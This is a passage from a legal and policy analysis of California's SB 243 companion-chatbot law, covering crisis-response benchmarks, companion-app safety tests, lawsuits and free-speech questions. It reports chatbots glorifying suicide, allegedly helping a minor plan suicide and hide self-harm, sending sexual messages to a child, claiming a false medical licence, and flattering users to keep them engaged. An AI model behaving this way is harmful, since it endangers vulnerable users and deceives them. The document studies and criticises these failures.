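How often a chatbot repeats a referral is, on its own, a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna did both fairly consistently, repeating the referral through an average of 8.17 refusals and asking about safety in 90.7% of replies after the change of subject.

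Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user. Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. This combination is worrying in a companion chatbot, because its user may already prefer it to other people.

The test used the models directly, without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. It would not have counted the banner in Claude's consumer app, for example, so real users might see more referrals than the test recorded. The simulated user also gave the same scripted answers however kindly the chatbot responded.

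A chatbot can also give an inadequate referral. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, the clinicians finalised a list of things a good reply should do and weighted them by importance. The median model scored 71.4% of the weighted total, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%.

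The models were better at recognising a crisis than at responding to it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians wanted. The near-perfect result from Nepal and colleagues is consistent with this, because they counted any recommendation to contact a person or service. In most of the conversations with a missing step, the model still offered some route to human help, but in 18% of them its final reply offered none. The median model avoided harmful content 94.5% of the time but met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation.

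SB 243 most clearly requires a chatbot to recognise a crisis, give a hotline number and avoid harmful content, which models already do well. A reply can meet these requirements even if a clinician would consider it poor. A legal standard based on good clinical judgement would be much harder to write and enforce. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, clinicians rating the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

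### Companion apps compared with assistants

Neither of those tests covered companion apps, which may add instructions and personas that change a model's behaviour. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the products as people use them. Researchers from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026. A language model played six invented people, from a teenager to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked each harmful reply.

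The companion apps, Replika and three Character.AI characters, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose assistants. Between 58% and 95% of the companion apps' conversations contained five or more. When the simulated user was planning suicide, the companions glorified it, moved the user closer to acting or provided harmful information more often than the assistants did.

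But the assistants varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 harmful behaviours, in the same range as the companion apps, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in between. Grok's result supports the legislature's decision to define companion chatbots by what they can do, since a law limited to products sold for companionship would not have covered Grok.

The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The list of harmful behaviours includes validating harmful beliefs and discouraging human contact, which SB 243 may not prohibit. Another behaviour on the list, replacing professional care, had the support of only four of the six experts who reviewed its definition. The invented users also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including Singlish, which some models may understand less well. GPT-5.4 was also judging another OpenAI model, which may have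 biased its scores. These problems might change the ranking of products with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap between Replika or Character.AI and the two safest assistants.

If the results are roughly right, they suggest that for companion apps, the rule on content matters more than the referral. A crisis banner does little good if the character below it then encourages the user. SB 243 covers both. An outsider can easily check whether a banner appears, but needs a study like this one to find out what a character writes over 20 turns.

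### Long conversations

Safeguards can weaken as a conversation continues. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly acknowledged this, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. The problem is especially important for companion chatbots because their users may talk to the same character for months.

Rein and colleagues found a modest difference even in short exchanges. Models averaged 74.2% on conversations with one user message and 68.5% on longer ones, nearly all of which had only three user messages. They could not establish why the scores differed. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in which testers tried to provoke failures. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement that kept the user engaged. These tests show that violations can occur under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users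 encounter them.

OpenAI reported better results from its own tests. In October 2025 it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of the replies met its standards, compared with 77% for the August version. It estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to cause mistakes for the first test and said that the error rates did not represent normal use, so ABC7 News was wrong to conclude that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time.

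OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system for risks that become clear only over time. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consult them in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT may then reply more carefully to a request that looks harmless by itself. In OpenAI's internal tests on suicide and self-harm, the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations and, on GPT-5.5 Instant, by 39% across separate conversations.

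Without the starting rates, these percentages do not show how often ChatGPT still fails. An increase from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves 40% of people with an unsafe reply and the second leaves 10%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about a sensitive subject.

SB 243 does not clearly require anything like this system. Its referral duty begins when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, and a worrying pattern over several weeks may never include such a statement. The duty to prevent harmful content is more useful here because it applies regardless of how long the user has been talking.

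### Whether referrals lead to help

None of these tests followed real people after a referral, so they cannot show whether anyone contacted a crisis service. Nepal and colleagues reviewed the closest evidence, which comes from other settings. They report that only a minority of people call when a crisis line appears beside their online searches about suicide. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis also miss their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward doing so but, on average, have not changed whether they do.

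People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the users who most need a crisis service may be the most likely to dismiss the notice. SB 243 has no rule for what a chatbot should do when that happens, which is a real gap. It is hard to say what the rule should be, because nobody has tested which kind of continued conversation works best. Nepal and colleagues suggest that chatbots could adapt the training given to lay people and ask why the user is reluctant.

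A "warm handoff", in which a professional puts the patient directly in touch with the next service, might help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot might come closer to a warm handoff if it opened a chat with a crisis counsellor, with the user's agreement, instead of showing a banner with a telephone number. SB 243 allows this but does not require it.

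Referrals can be worth requiring even though the evidence for them is weak. They are easy to add once an operator can detect suicidal messages, and even a low response rate could matter on a large service. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate contacted a crisis service because of a referral, that would be 12,000 people a week. The 1% is an assumption. To measure the real rate, an operator would have to work with a crisis service to count how many people followed its referrals, which SB 243 does not require.

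## The right to sue

Section 22605 lets a person sue if a breach of SB 243 has caused them an "injury in fact". The right covers every duty in the law, from the notices to the suicide protocol. The text enacted by the California Legislature allows a successful plaintiff to recover all of the following:

- an injunction, which is a court order to stop or change a practice
- actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater
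- reasonable legal fees and costs

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so a family with a $5,000 claim would struggle to find a lawyer if SB 243 did not let it recover its legal fees from the operator when it wins. The law does not give an operator that wins the same right.

The section refers to a "person", not a "user", so a parent can probably sue over their own injury as well as on behalf of a child. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine could not sue under it, because both boys died before the law took effect.

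### What counts as an injury

The California Legislature's analysis of 15 July 2025 describes injury in fact as a concrete, not hypothetical, harm that the plaintiff has personally suffered or is about to suffer. Voters added the same phrase to California's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, and the California Supreme Court gave it this meaning in *Kwikset* (2011), so a court would probably read SB 243 the same way.

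The analysis gives self-harm, a worsening mental health condition and a diagnosable psychological injury as examples. A user might have a claim if a chatbot failed to give a required crisis referral and the user then had a mental health episode.

A missing notice does not by itself give a user a claim. If an operator fails to send a break reminder to a user it knows is a minor during a four-hour conversation, it has broken the law, but a teenager who was not harmed has no injury to sue over. A man who paid for a subscription because he thought he was talking to a real woman would have a better case, since he lost money. *Kwikset* involved a similar loss, by people who bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A."

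Private plaintiffs must show an injury, which makes some duties almost impossible for them to enforce. It is hard to see how an unpublished suicide protocol or a late annual report would injure anyone in particular.

### Proving causation after a suicide

The injury must also result from the violation, so a family suing under SB 243 over a death has to show that a violation led to it, not just that a chatbot contributed.

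Suppose a user often writes about suicide, the app never shows a crisis referral, and the user dies. The family would argue that a referral would probably have led the user to get help, or at least interrupted the conversation. The saved chats could show how the chatbot replied and how soon the death followed. The operator would answer that most people who see a crisis line do not call it, as limited evidence from online searches suggests. It might also point to an earlier illness or a family crisis.

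The family would not have to prove that the missing referral was the only cause. In California negligence cases, the defendant's conduct need only have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. Section 22605 does not specify a test for causation, but a court would probably apply a similar one.

Causation is easier to argue if the chatbot encouraged the suicide or gave advice on how to do it. But the operator could then argue that it did maintain a protocol and that a single failure of the protocol is not a violation. A family may therefore have strong evidence of either a violation or causation, but not both.

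Plaintiffs also try to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group suing OpenAI over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, emphasises that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. This makes it harder for OpenAI to blame something else, but does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

### What "per violation" could cost

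SB 243 does not explain how to count violations. The choice could change an award many times over.

Suppose a user mentions suicide three times in each of 20 conversations, and the app never shows a referral. The user later proves that this failure led to $8,000 in therapy costs. The table shows what the operator would owe that user, and the total if 500 people proved identical claims.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Statutory damages | Award to one user | Award to 500 users |
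|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 1 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4 million |
| Each conversation | 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Each omitted notice | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $30 million |

If the court counts violations by user, the $1,000 is irrelevant because the therapy cost more. According to the legislature's July analysis, this would usually be the result, since anyone with a real injury would almost certainly have lost more than $1,000. If a court counts violations by conversation or by notice, it is much less certain that the losses would exceed the statutory damages.

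The number of violations may depend on how each duty is worded. The suicide provision requires operators to maintain a protocol, so an operator could argue that one bad protocol is one violation, even if it led to many missed referrals. Break reminders are due "at least every three hours", so each missed reminder looks more like a separate violation.

California courts have faced this problem under other consumer laws. In *Jayhill* (1973), a case about encyclopaedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard false statements, however many that person heard. A court could follow this approach and use the first row of the table, but it would not have to, because *Jayhill* concerned penalties under a different statute.

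### Class actions and arbitration

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. VonCannon and colleagues warned companies to expect class actions under SB 243. But the injury requirement is a serious obstacle. Whether a missing referral harmed someone depends on that person's health and conversations, and courts are reluctant to approve a class when each member's claim needs its own investigation.

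Claims about money or data suit class actions better. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 13 October 2026 over its collection of children's data. A company may collect data from thousands of children in much the same way. The closest equivalent under SB 243 would be a group of subscribers who all paid because an app led them to think its characters were human.

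An operator's terms of service may also require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. SB 243 does not prohibit this, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce such clauses, including those that waive class actions. There are some ways around them:

- California lets minors cancel most contracts, so a child may be able to escape an arbitration clause.
- A parent who never accepted the terms can argue that they do not apply to the parent's own claim.
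- California courts will not enforce a clause that stops a person from seeking, in any forum, an injunction to protect the public.

In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case concerns competition in cloud computing, and Microsoft does not operate ChatGPT, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a court would treat an SB 243 claim against an operator.

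### Whether public prosecutors can enforce the law

SB 243 does not name an enforcement agency, and Daily Journal notes that the law provides no civil penalties. The Office of Suicide Prevention will receive the annual reports, but the law gives it no power to punish an operator that fails to send one.

Public prosecutors can probably enforce SB 243 through the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Courts generally treat a business's violation of another law as an unlawful practice. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They do not have to show that anyone was injured, so they could sue over a missing notice or an unpublished protocol when no private plaintiff could.

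Section 22606 supports this route by making SB 243's duties and remedies "cumulative", meaning they add to those in other laws without replacing them. An operator would therefore struggle to argue that a private lawsuit is the only way to enforce SB 243. The section also means that an operator cannot defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it complied with SB 243.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot recover damages for psychological harm under it. Prosecutors have limited staff, and no law requires them to check whether companion apps comply. As of early December 2026, no California prosecutor is known to have brought a case based on SB 243.

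Prosecutors elsewhere have sued chatbot companies under more general laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Florida had brought a similar case in June. Kentucky sued Character.AI over alleged misrepresentations to parents and minors, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents that case as a model for other states.

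Pennsylvania relied on its medical licensing law. According to Dechert, a law firm, the state alleges that a Character.AI character called Emilie offered psychiatric assessments, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. California's Attorney General could bring many similar claims without SB 243, which would mainly help a prosecutor in cases where an operator made no false statement but omitted a notice or had no suicide protocol.

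### Negligence and product liability suits

Most families who have sued over chatbot deaths have relied on negligence and product liability. The table compares these claims with the two routes that use SB 243.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | A violation, and an injury that resulted from it | Injunction, actual or statutory damages, legal fees |
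| Negligence | Carelessness that was a substantial factor in the harm | Actual damages, and sometimes punitive damages |
| Strict product liability | A defective product that caused the harm, even if the company was careful | Actual damages, and sometimes punitive damages |
| Unfair Competition Law, used by a prosecutor | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Injunction, repayment to victims, civil penalties |

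A family whose child has died can seek far more than $1,000 in an ordinary negligence or product liability case. Those claims can also challenge design choices that SB 243 does not regulate, such as how strongly a chatbot encourages attachment.

SB 243 may also help a family prove negligence. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. An operator with no suicide protocol could face this presumption, although the family would still have to prove causation.

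#### The Character.AI cases

Megan Garcia's case over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, produced the most important early ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). Tech Justice Law, which represented her, says the judge also refused to dismiss the company's founders from the case and found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers.

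The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on what caused the death. No jury decided that question either, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case along with several others. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms.

#### The OpenAI cases

In California, one court is handling most of the cases against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that plaintiffs sued in several counties, including Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego, and that the courts brought the cases together in San Francisco because they involve common questions. The cases remain separate, but one judge manages the pretrial work for all of them.

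*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) describes twelve coordinated cases in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). The cases mostly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and the first group also included claims under the Unfair Competition Law, as *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

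A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would rule out strict product liability and leave the families to prove carelessness. The families argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a product defect. The Florida ruling helps them, but it does not bind a California court. SB 243 avoids the dispute because its duties apply whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

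Tech Justice Law's summary of three suits it filed in October 2026 lists no claim under SB 243. In one of the suits, the Habib case, the family would have had difficulty relying on the law. Mathias died in April 2026, after it took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, and SB 243 defines an operator by its service to users in California.

### Lawsuits that plead SB 243

At least two lawsuits filed since January 2026 include a claim under SB 243. Both are about a month old or less, and no court is known to have ruled on an SB 243 claim.

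#### Emma v. Google

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a case filed on 4 November on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. She began using Google's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, on a school-issued Chromebook in December 2025. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot. The complaint alleges that the chatbot told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her self-harm from her family. She is suing under SB 243 and also for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress.

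If the allegations are true, the chatbot produced the kind of content that a suicide protocol must prevent. The complaint also alleges that Google never alerted her school or parents, but SB 243 does not require such alerts. Google could argue that AI Mode is a search tool and not a companion chatbot. The case would then be an early test of how the law's definition applies to general-purpose assistants.

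The girl's location may also be a problem. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes what appears to be the same case, brought by a North Carolina couple and now in federal court in California. Google serves users in California, so it can be an operator, but it is less clear whether its duties under SB 243 extend to a girl in another state. Her lawyers could point out that the duties refer to "the user" and that Google is based in California. Google could answer that courts usually presume California laws do not apply to events elsewhere.

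#### Connelly's suit over PolyBuzz

The second case concerns PolyBuzz, a companion app with more than 50 million downloads on Google's app store. Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, reports that Nadeze Connelly, a California mother, sued Google and the app's maker, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, in Los Angeles in the first week of December. Her nine-year-old daughter allegedly found the app through a YouTube advertisement and could use it despite its 17+ rating. A character posing as a classmate then allegedly sent the girl sexual messages. Connelly alleges negligence, product liability and a violation of SB 243, and seeks damages for emotional distress.

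The case for injury looks fairly strong, because Connelly says her daughter's behaviour changed and she now needs continuing therapy. There is also some evidence that the operator knew the girl's age, since she reportedly indicated in an early chat that she was under 13. Cloud Whale could argue that no employee read that chat.

Proving a violation may be harder, because a character that only narrates sexual acts in text may not break SB 243's rule on sexual content. Cloud Whale might also argue that PolyBuzz's "Pure Mode", which blocks age-inappropriate conversations, was a reasonable measure. That defence would be weak if the mode was off for a user who had said she was under 13.

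Google did not make PolyBuzz, so to hold it liable under SB 243, Connelly would have to persuade the court that offering an app in a store counts as making the chatbot platform "available" to users. The negligence claim against Google seems more natural, since she alleges that YouTube advertised the app on an account associated with a child under 13.

### Too many lawsuits or too little enforcement

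TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer. In a letter quoted in the legislature's July 2025 analysis, their coalition argued that a single enforcer would be more consistent and could give companies guidance. It said private suits were "prone to abuse" and encouraged secret settlements, from which other companies learn little about how to comply.

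The coalition's example, a glitch that delays a three-hour notice, is weak because a user would need to show that the delay caused an injury. But a weak claim can still be expensive to fight, and the risk of paying the other side's legal fees gives companies a reason to settle. The point about settlements is stronger, because the settlement of Garcia's case, while sparing her family a trial, left the main questions about causation unanswered.

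Industry groups made a further argument in 2026 against SB 300, Senator Padilla's bill to remove the words "reasonable measures" from the rule on sexual content. They told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that this change, combined with private lawsuits, risked "de facto strict liability", where a company with good safeguards could be liable for one bad output, just like a company with none. The committee's staff replied that such a large risk would raise significant questions about whether the products were safe for minors. That is a fair reply, but it does not address the complaint that the bill would treat careful and careless companies alike.

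Advocates such as Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California worried instead that injured people would have too little redress. The right to sue usually helps only after somebody has been hurt, and the September 2025 amendments removed the independent audits that might have found problems sooner. Because only injured people can sue, an operator could also leave out notices for millions of users and face few private claims.

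Two known lawsuits in eleven months are far fewer than industry feared, though it is early, and some filings may have gone unreported. Giving the Attorney General explicit power to enforce SB 243 and issue guidance would answer some of the objections from both sides. Keeping private lawsuits would still be useful, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal records, including how often its software misses suicidal messages. SB 243 does not require operators to publish that figure.

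## Free speech objections and federal override

A company sued under SB 243 could also argue that the provision it broke violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, or that federal law overrides it. Senator Padilla acknowledged both risks at a hearing in July 2025. On free speech, he said "we've tried to tailor that language very narrowly", according to Daily Journal. No court is known to have ruled on either argument. If a court did strike down one provision, the others would probably remain in force, because SB 243 has a clause to preserve them.

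### How courts test laws on speech

When a law regulates speech, the court has to choose how strictly to review it, and that choice often decides the case.

A law is content-based if officials must examine the content of a message to know whether someone broke the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the state to have a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. Courts also presume these laws unconstitutional, according to the California Legislature's April 2025 analysis. They apply a less strict test to laws that regulate speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as noise limits.

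Freedom of speech includes the right not to speak, so a state also needs a justification for making a company publish something. But courts are more lenient when a state requires companies to disclose commercial facts. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, the facts must be accurate and uncontroversial, and the requirement must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest without being unduly burdensome.

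*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which worried legislators drafting SB 243, shows how much the choice of legal test matters. The case concerned a requirement that social media companies report on their content moderation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement was content-based. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, partly because the state had less burdensome options.

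In a July 2025 analysis, California legislative committee staff gave several reasons why SB 243's reports might better withstand a free speech challenge. The reports were narrower and less frequent, did not require operators to adopt any particular speech policy, and concerned suicide risk instead of political opinion. The later switch to counting crisis referrals reduced the legal risk further. Some risk remains because operators must still describe their protocols for suicide content, which is a little like describing a moderation policy.

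### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

In a letter about the spring 2025 draft of SB 243, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that the bill would fail strict scrutiny. The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis quotes the letter.

| Provision | EFF's objection | What happened to the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use | It restricts speech to everyone, including adults, without clear evidence that chatbot addiction is serious enough to justify this | Removed |
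| Suicide protocol | It regulates speech by content, and what counts as a sufficient protocol is vague | Kept, but reworded |
| Warning that companions may not suit some minors | It assumes that all companion chatbots pose risks to minors | Kept |

Only the first of the three objections is out of date. The staff did not directly answer any of them, because their constitutional discussion in July 2025 covered only the annual reports and the notice that a chatbot is not human. The quoted parts of EFF's letter do not object to that notice.

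### Applying the tests to SB 243

#### The not-human notice

Staff expected courts to uphold the notice under the lighter *Zauderer* test. The notice states an uncontroversial fact, that a chatbot is not human, and the state has a substantial interest in preventing confusion, particularly among vulnerable users.

Staff also warned that courts might question how often the notice appeared. The enacted notice is easier to defend than the version staff analysed, which would have appeared every three hours, because it is required only where a reasonable person would be misled. Preventing deception is the most familiar reason for requiring disclosures from businesses. Studies suggesting that such labels have little effect would probably not lead a court to strike down the notice under the lighter test, but they would matter more under strict scrutiny.

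The break reminder for known minors is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. It combines a fact, that the chatbot is not human, with advice to take a break. A company could object to having to repeat the government's opinion about how long a teenager should use its product.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, is making a similar argument against mental health warnings on social media. In October 2026 it challenged AB 56, a California law that will require them. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's claim that the state is forcing services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. NetChoice sued New York over similar labels on 13 November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). SB 243's reminder is milder than a health warning, and operators can choose the wording. It will probably survive a challenge, but that is less certain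 than it is for the not-human notice.

#### The suitability warning

SB 243's warning is hard to call false because operators have to tell users only that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some" minors, and few products are suitable for every minor. EFF responded that the risk depends on how a company programs and trains its chatbot, and that even judging a chatbot good or bad can be subjective.

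In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The evidence on how companion chatbots affect teenagers is also mixed. But SB 243 does not require operators to say that their products cause an illness, and companion apps have performed poorly in tests with simulated suicidal users, which supports a warning about at least some minors.

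The AB 56 case should help clarify whether SB 243's warning is lawful. If courts uphold AB 56's mental health warning on social media, they should also uphold SB 243's weaker one. SB 243's warning could survive even if they strike down AB 56's, because it makes a smaller claim.

#### The suicide protocol

The crisis referral is easier to defend than the rest of the protocol. A hotline's existence and telephone number are facts, so a court could apply the lighter test for factual disclosures, although what the user writes triggers the referral.

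The duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content is the part of SB 243 most open to a First Amendment challenge. A court would have to examine what a chatbot wrote to decide whether the protocol had to prevent it. If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, this duty would probably face strict scrutiny. EFF accepted that the state likely has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, so the dispute would be about whether the duty is narrow enough.

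The September amendments made this duty harder to defend in one respect, because they changed the protocol's aim from "addressing" users' suicidal thoughts to preventing suicide content, which is closer to restricting speech on a subject. The duty covers adults, and "content" is undefined, so it could arguably include a scene in a novel the user is writing. The law still contains the phrase "including, but not limited to", which EFF called vague.

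In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The decision does not bind California courts, but under its reasoning, a duty to block instructions for a particular user's suicide would be more likely to survive a free speech challenge than a duty to block everything that might encourage suicide. A California court could also uphold the provision by reading "content" narrowly.

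### Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output

This question matters most for the duty to prevent suicide content and the rule on sexual content for known minors. It matters less for the notices and referrals, because those require the operator itself to speak.

#### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate users' posts. The majority generally treated the companies' editorial choices as protected speech, even when algorithms carried them out. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis.

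In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the First Amendment protects the result when an algorithm only carries out a person's choice about what to publish. If a company leaves that decision to a large language model, she reasoned, it is less clear that any human made an expressive choice. Her opinion does not bind other courts, but the California Legislature's July 2026 analysis of Adam's Law relied on it heavily.

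A more recent ruling could help both sides. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube had relied on *Moody*. Davila agreed that moderation can be expressive, but called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' interests. A platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts they will watch them, not because the company thinks cats are good.

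California could argue that a companion chatbot is similar if its operator has tuned it to write whatever keeps a lonely user talking. But Davila also described a company's decision to bar self-harm content as a value judgement. An operator could cite this to argue that the state may not make that judgement on the company's behalf.

#### The ruling in the Setzer case

The best-known ruling on chatbot output is the May 2025 order in Megan Garcia's case. Character.AI's maker asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims on free speech grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared talking to its characters with talking to characters in video games, a medium the First Amendment protects.

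Conway was not persuaded. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Courthouse News reported that she had said such models "are not speech", but it quoted her as saying only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. A report republished by MTSU, a university in Tennessee, adds the words "at this stage", so the company could have raised the defence again later.

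Conway also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech from its chatbots. She did not decide how far that right goes or whether it would defeat any of Garcia's claims. The case settled before an appeals court reviewed her order. The order does not bind California courts or resolve what a state may require by statute.

OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, and told a federal court in October 2026 that free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

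#### The argument for protection

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, asked Conway to let an appeals court review her order immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the rights at stake belong to people, not software. Developers make expressive choices when they train and tune a model, and users shape its replies through what they write. The resulting words communicate ideas, and FIRE considers them speech regardless of the technology.

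FIRE also relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court said the First Amendment covers creating, distributing and consuming speech.

Supporters of free speech protection for chatbot output worry about what governments could do without it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a government requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what it may contain. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's ruling unfortunate.

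#### The argument against protection

In their 2026 analysis, the committee staff started from the same premise as FIRE, that only people have these rights, but reached a different conclusion. A traditional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, so its message can be traced to a person. A language model may write something its developer neither planned nor expected. The law professor Cass Sunstein compared this to Frankenstein's monster, arguing that restricting what the monster says probably does not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. The staff concluded that the state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own", unless a court with authority over the question rules otherwise.

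This is a good argument against the developer's claim, especially when a chatbot says something its maker tried to prevent. It is weaker when a company has written detailed instructions for what a character should say. The staff also quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who warn that a line based on human involvement would be unclear.

The staff overstated how much legal scholars agree with them. They quoted Volokh and colleagues as writing that AI programs "have no self to express", but that article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), leans toward protecting AI output, mainly because users have a right to listen and to speak. This is the strongest argument for protection, because a reader's interest in a text does not depend on whether anyone meant to write it. The staff mainly answered that courts might not extend children's right to information to text designed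 to keep them engaged. That answer concerns only children, so it does not defend the suicide protocol when the user is an adult.

### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state laws. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court read this protection broadly, and FIRE notes that hundreds of courts followed that reading. If Section 230 covered chatbot replies, operators could use it as a defense against some claims under SB 243.

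Section 230 probably does not cover text that a company's own model generates. The protection applies to information provided by "another" person or company, and anyone who helps create the content "in whole or in part" counts as providing it. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

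An operator could claim Section 230 protection by arguing that its model only rearranges what other people have written, or that the user's prompt produced the reply. Character.AI could add that a user wrote the character's description. Section 230 may well protect the company from a claim about that description alone, but the company's model writes the replies. An operator that calls those replies its own speech under the First Amendment would also struggle to argue that somebody else provided them.

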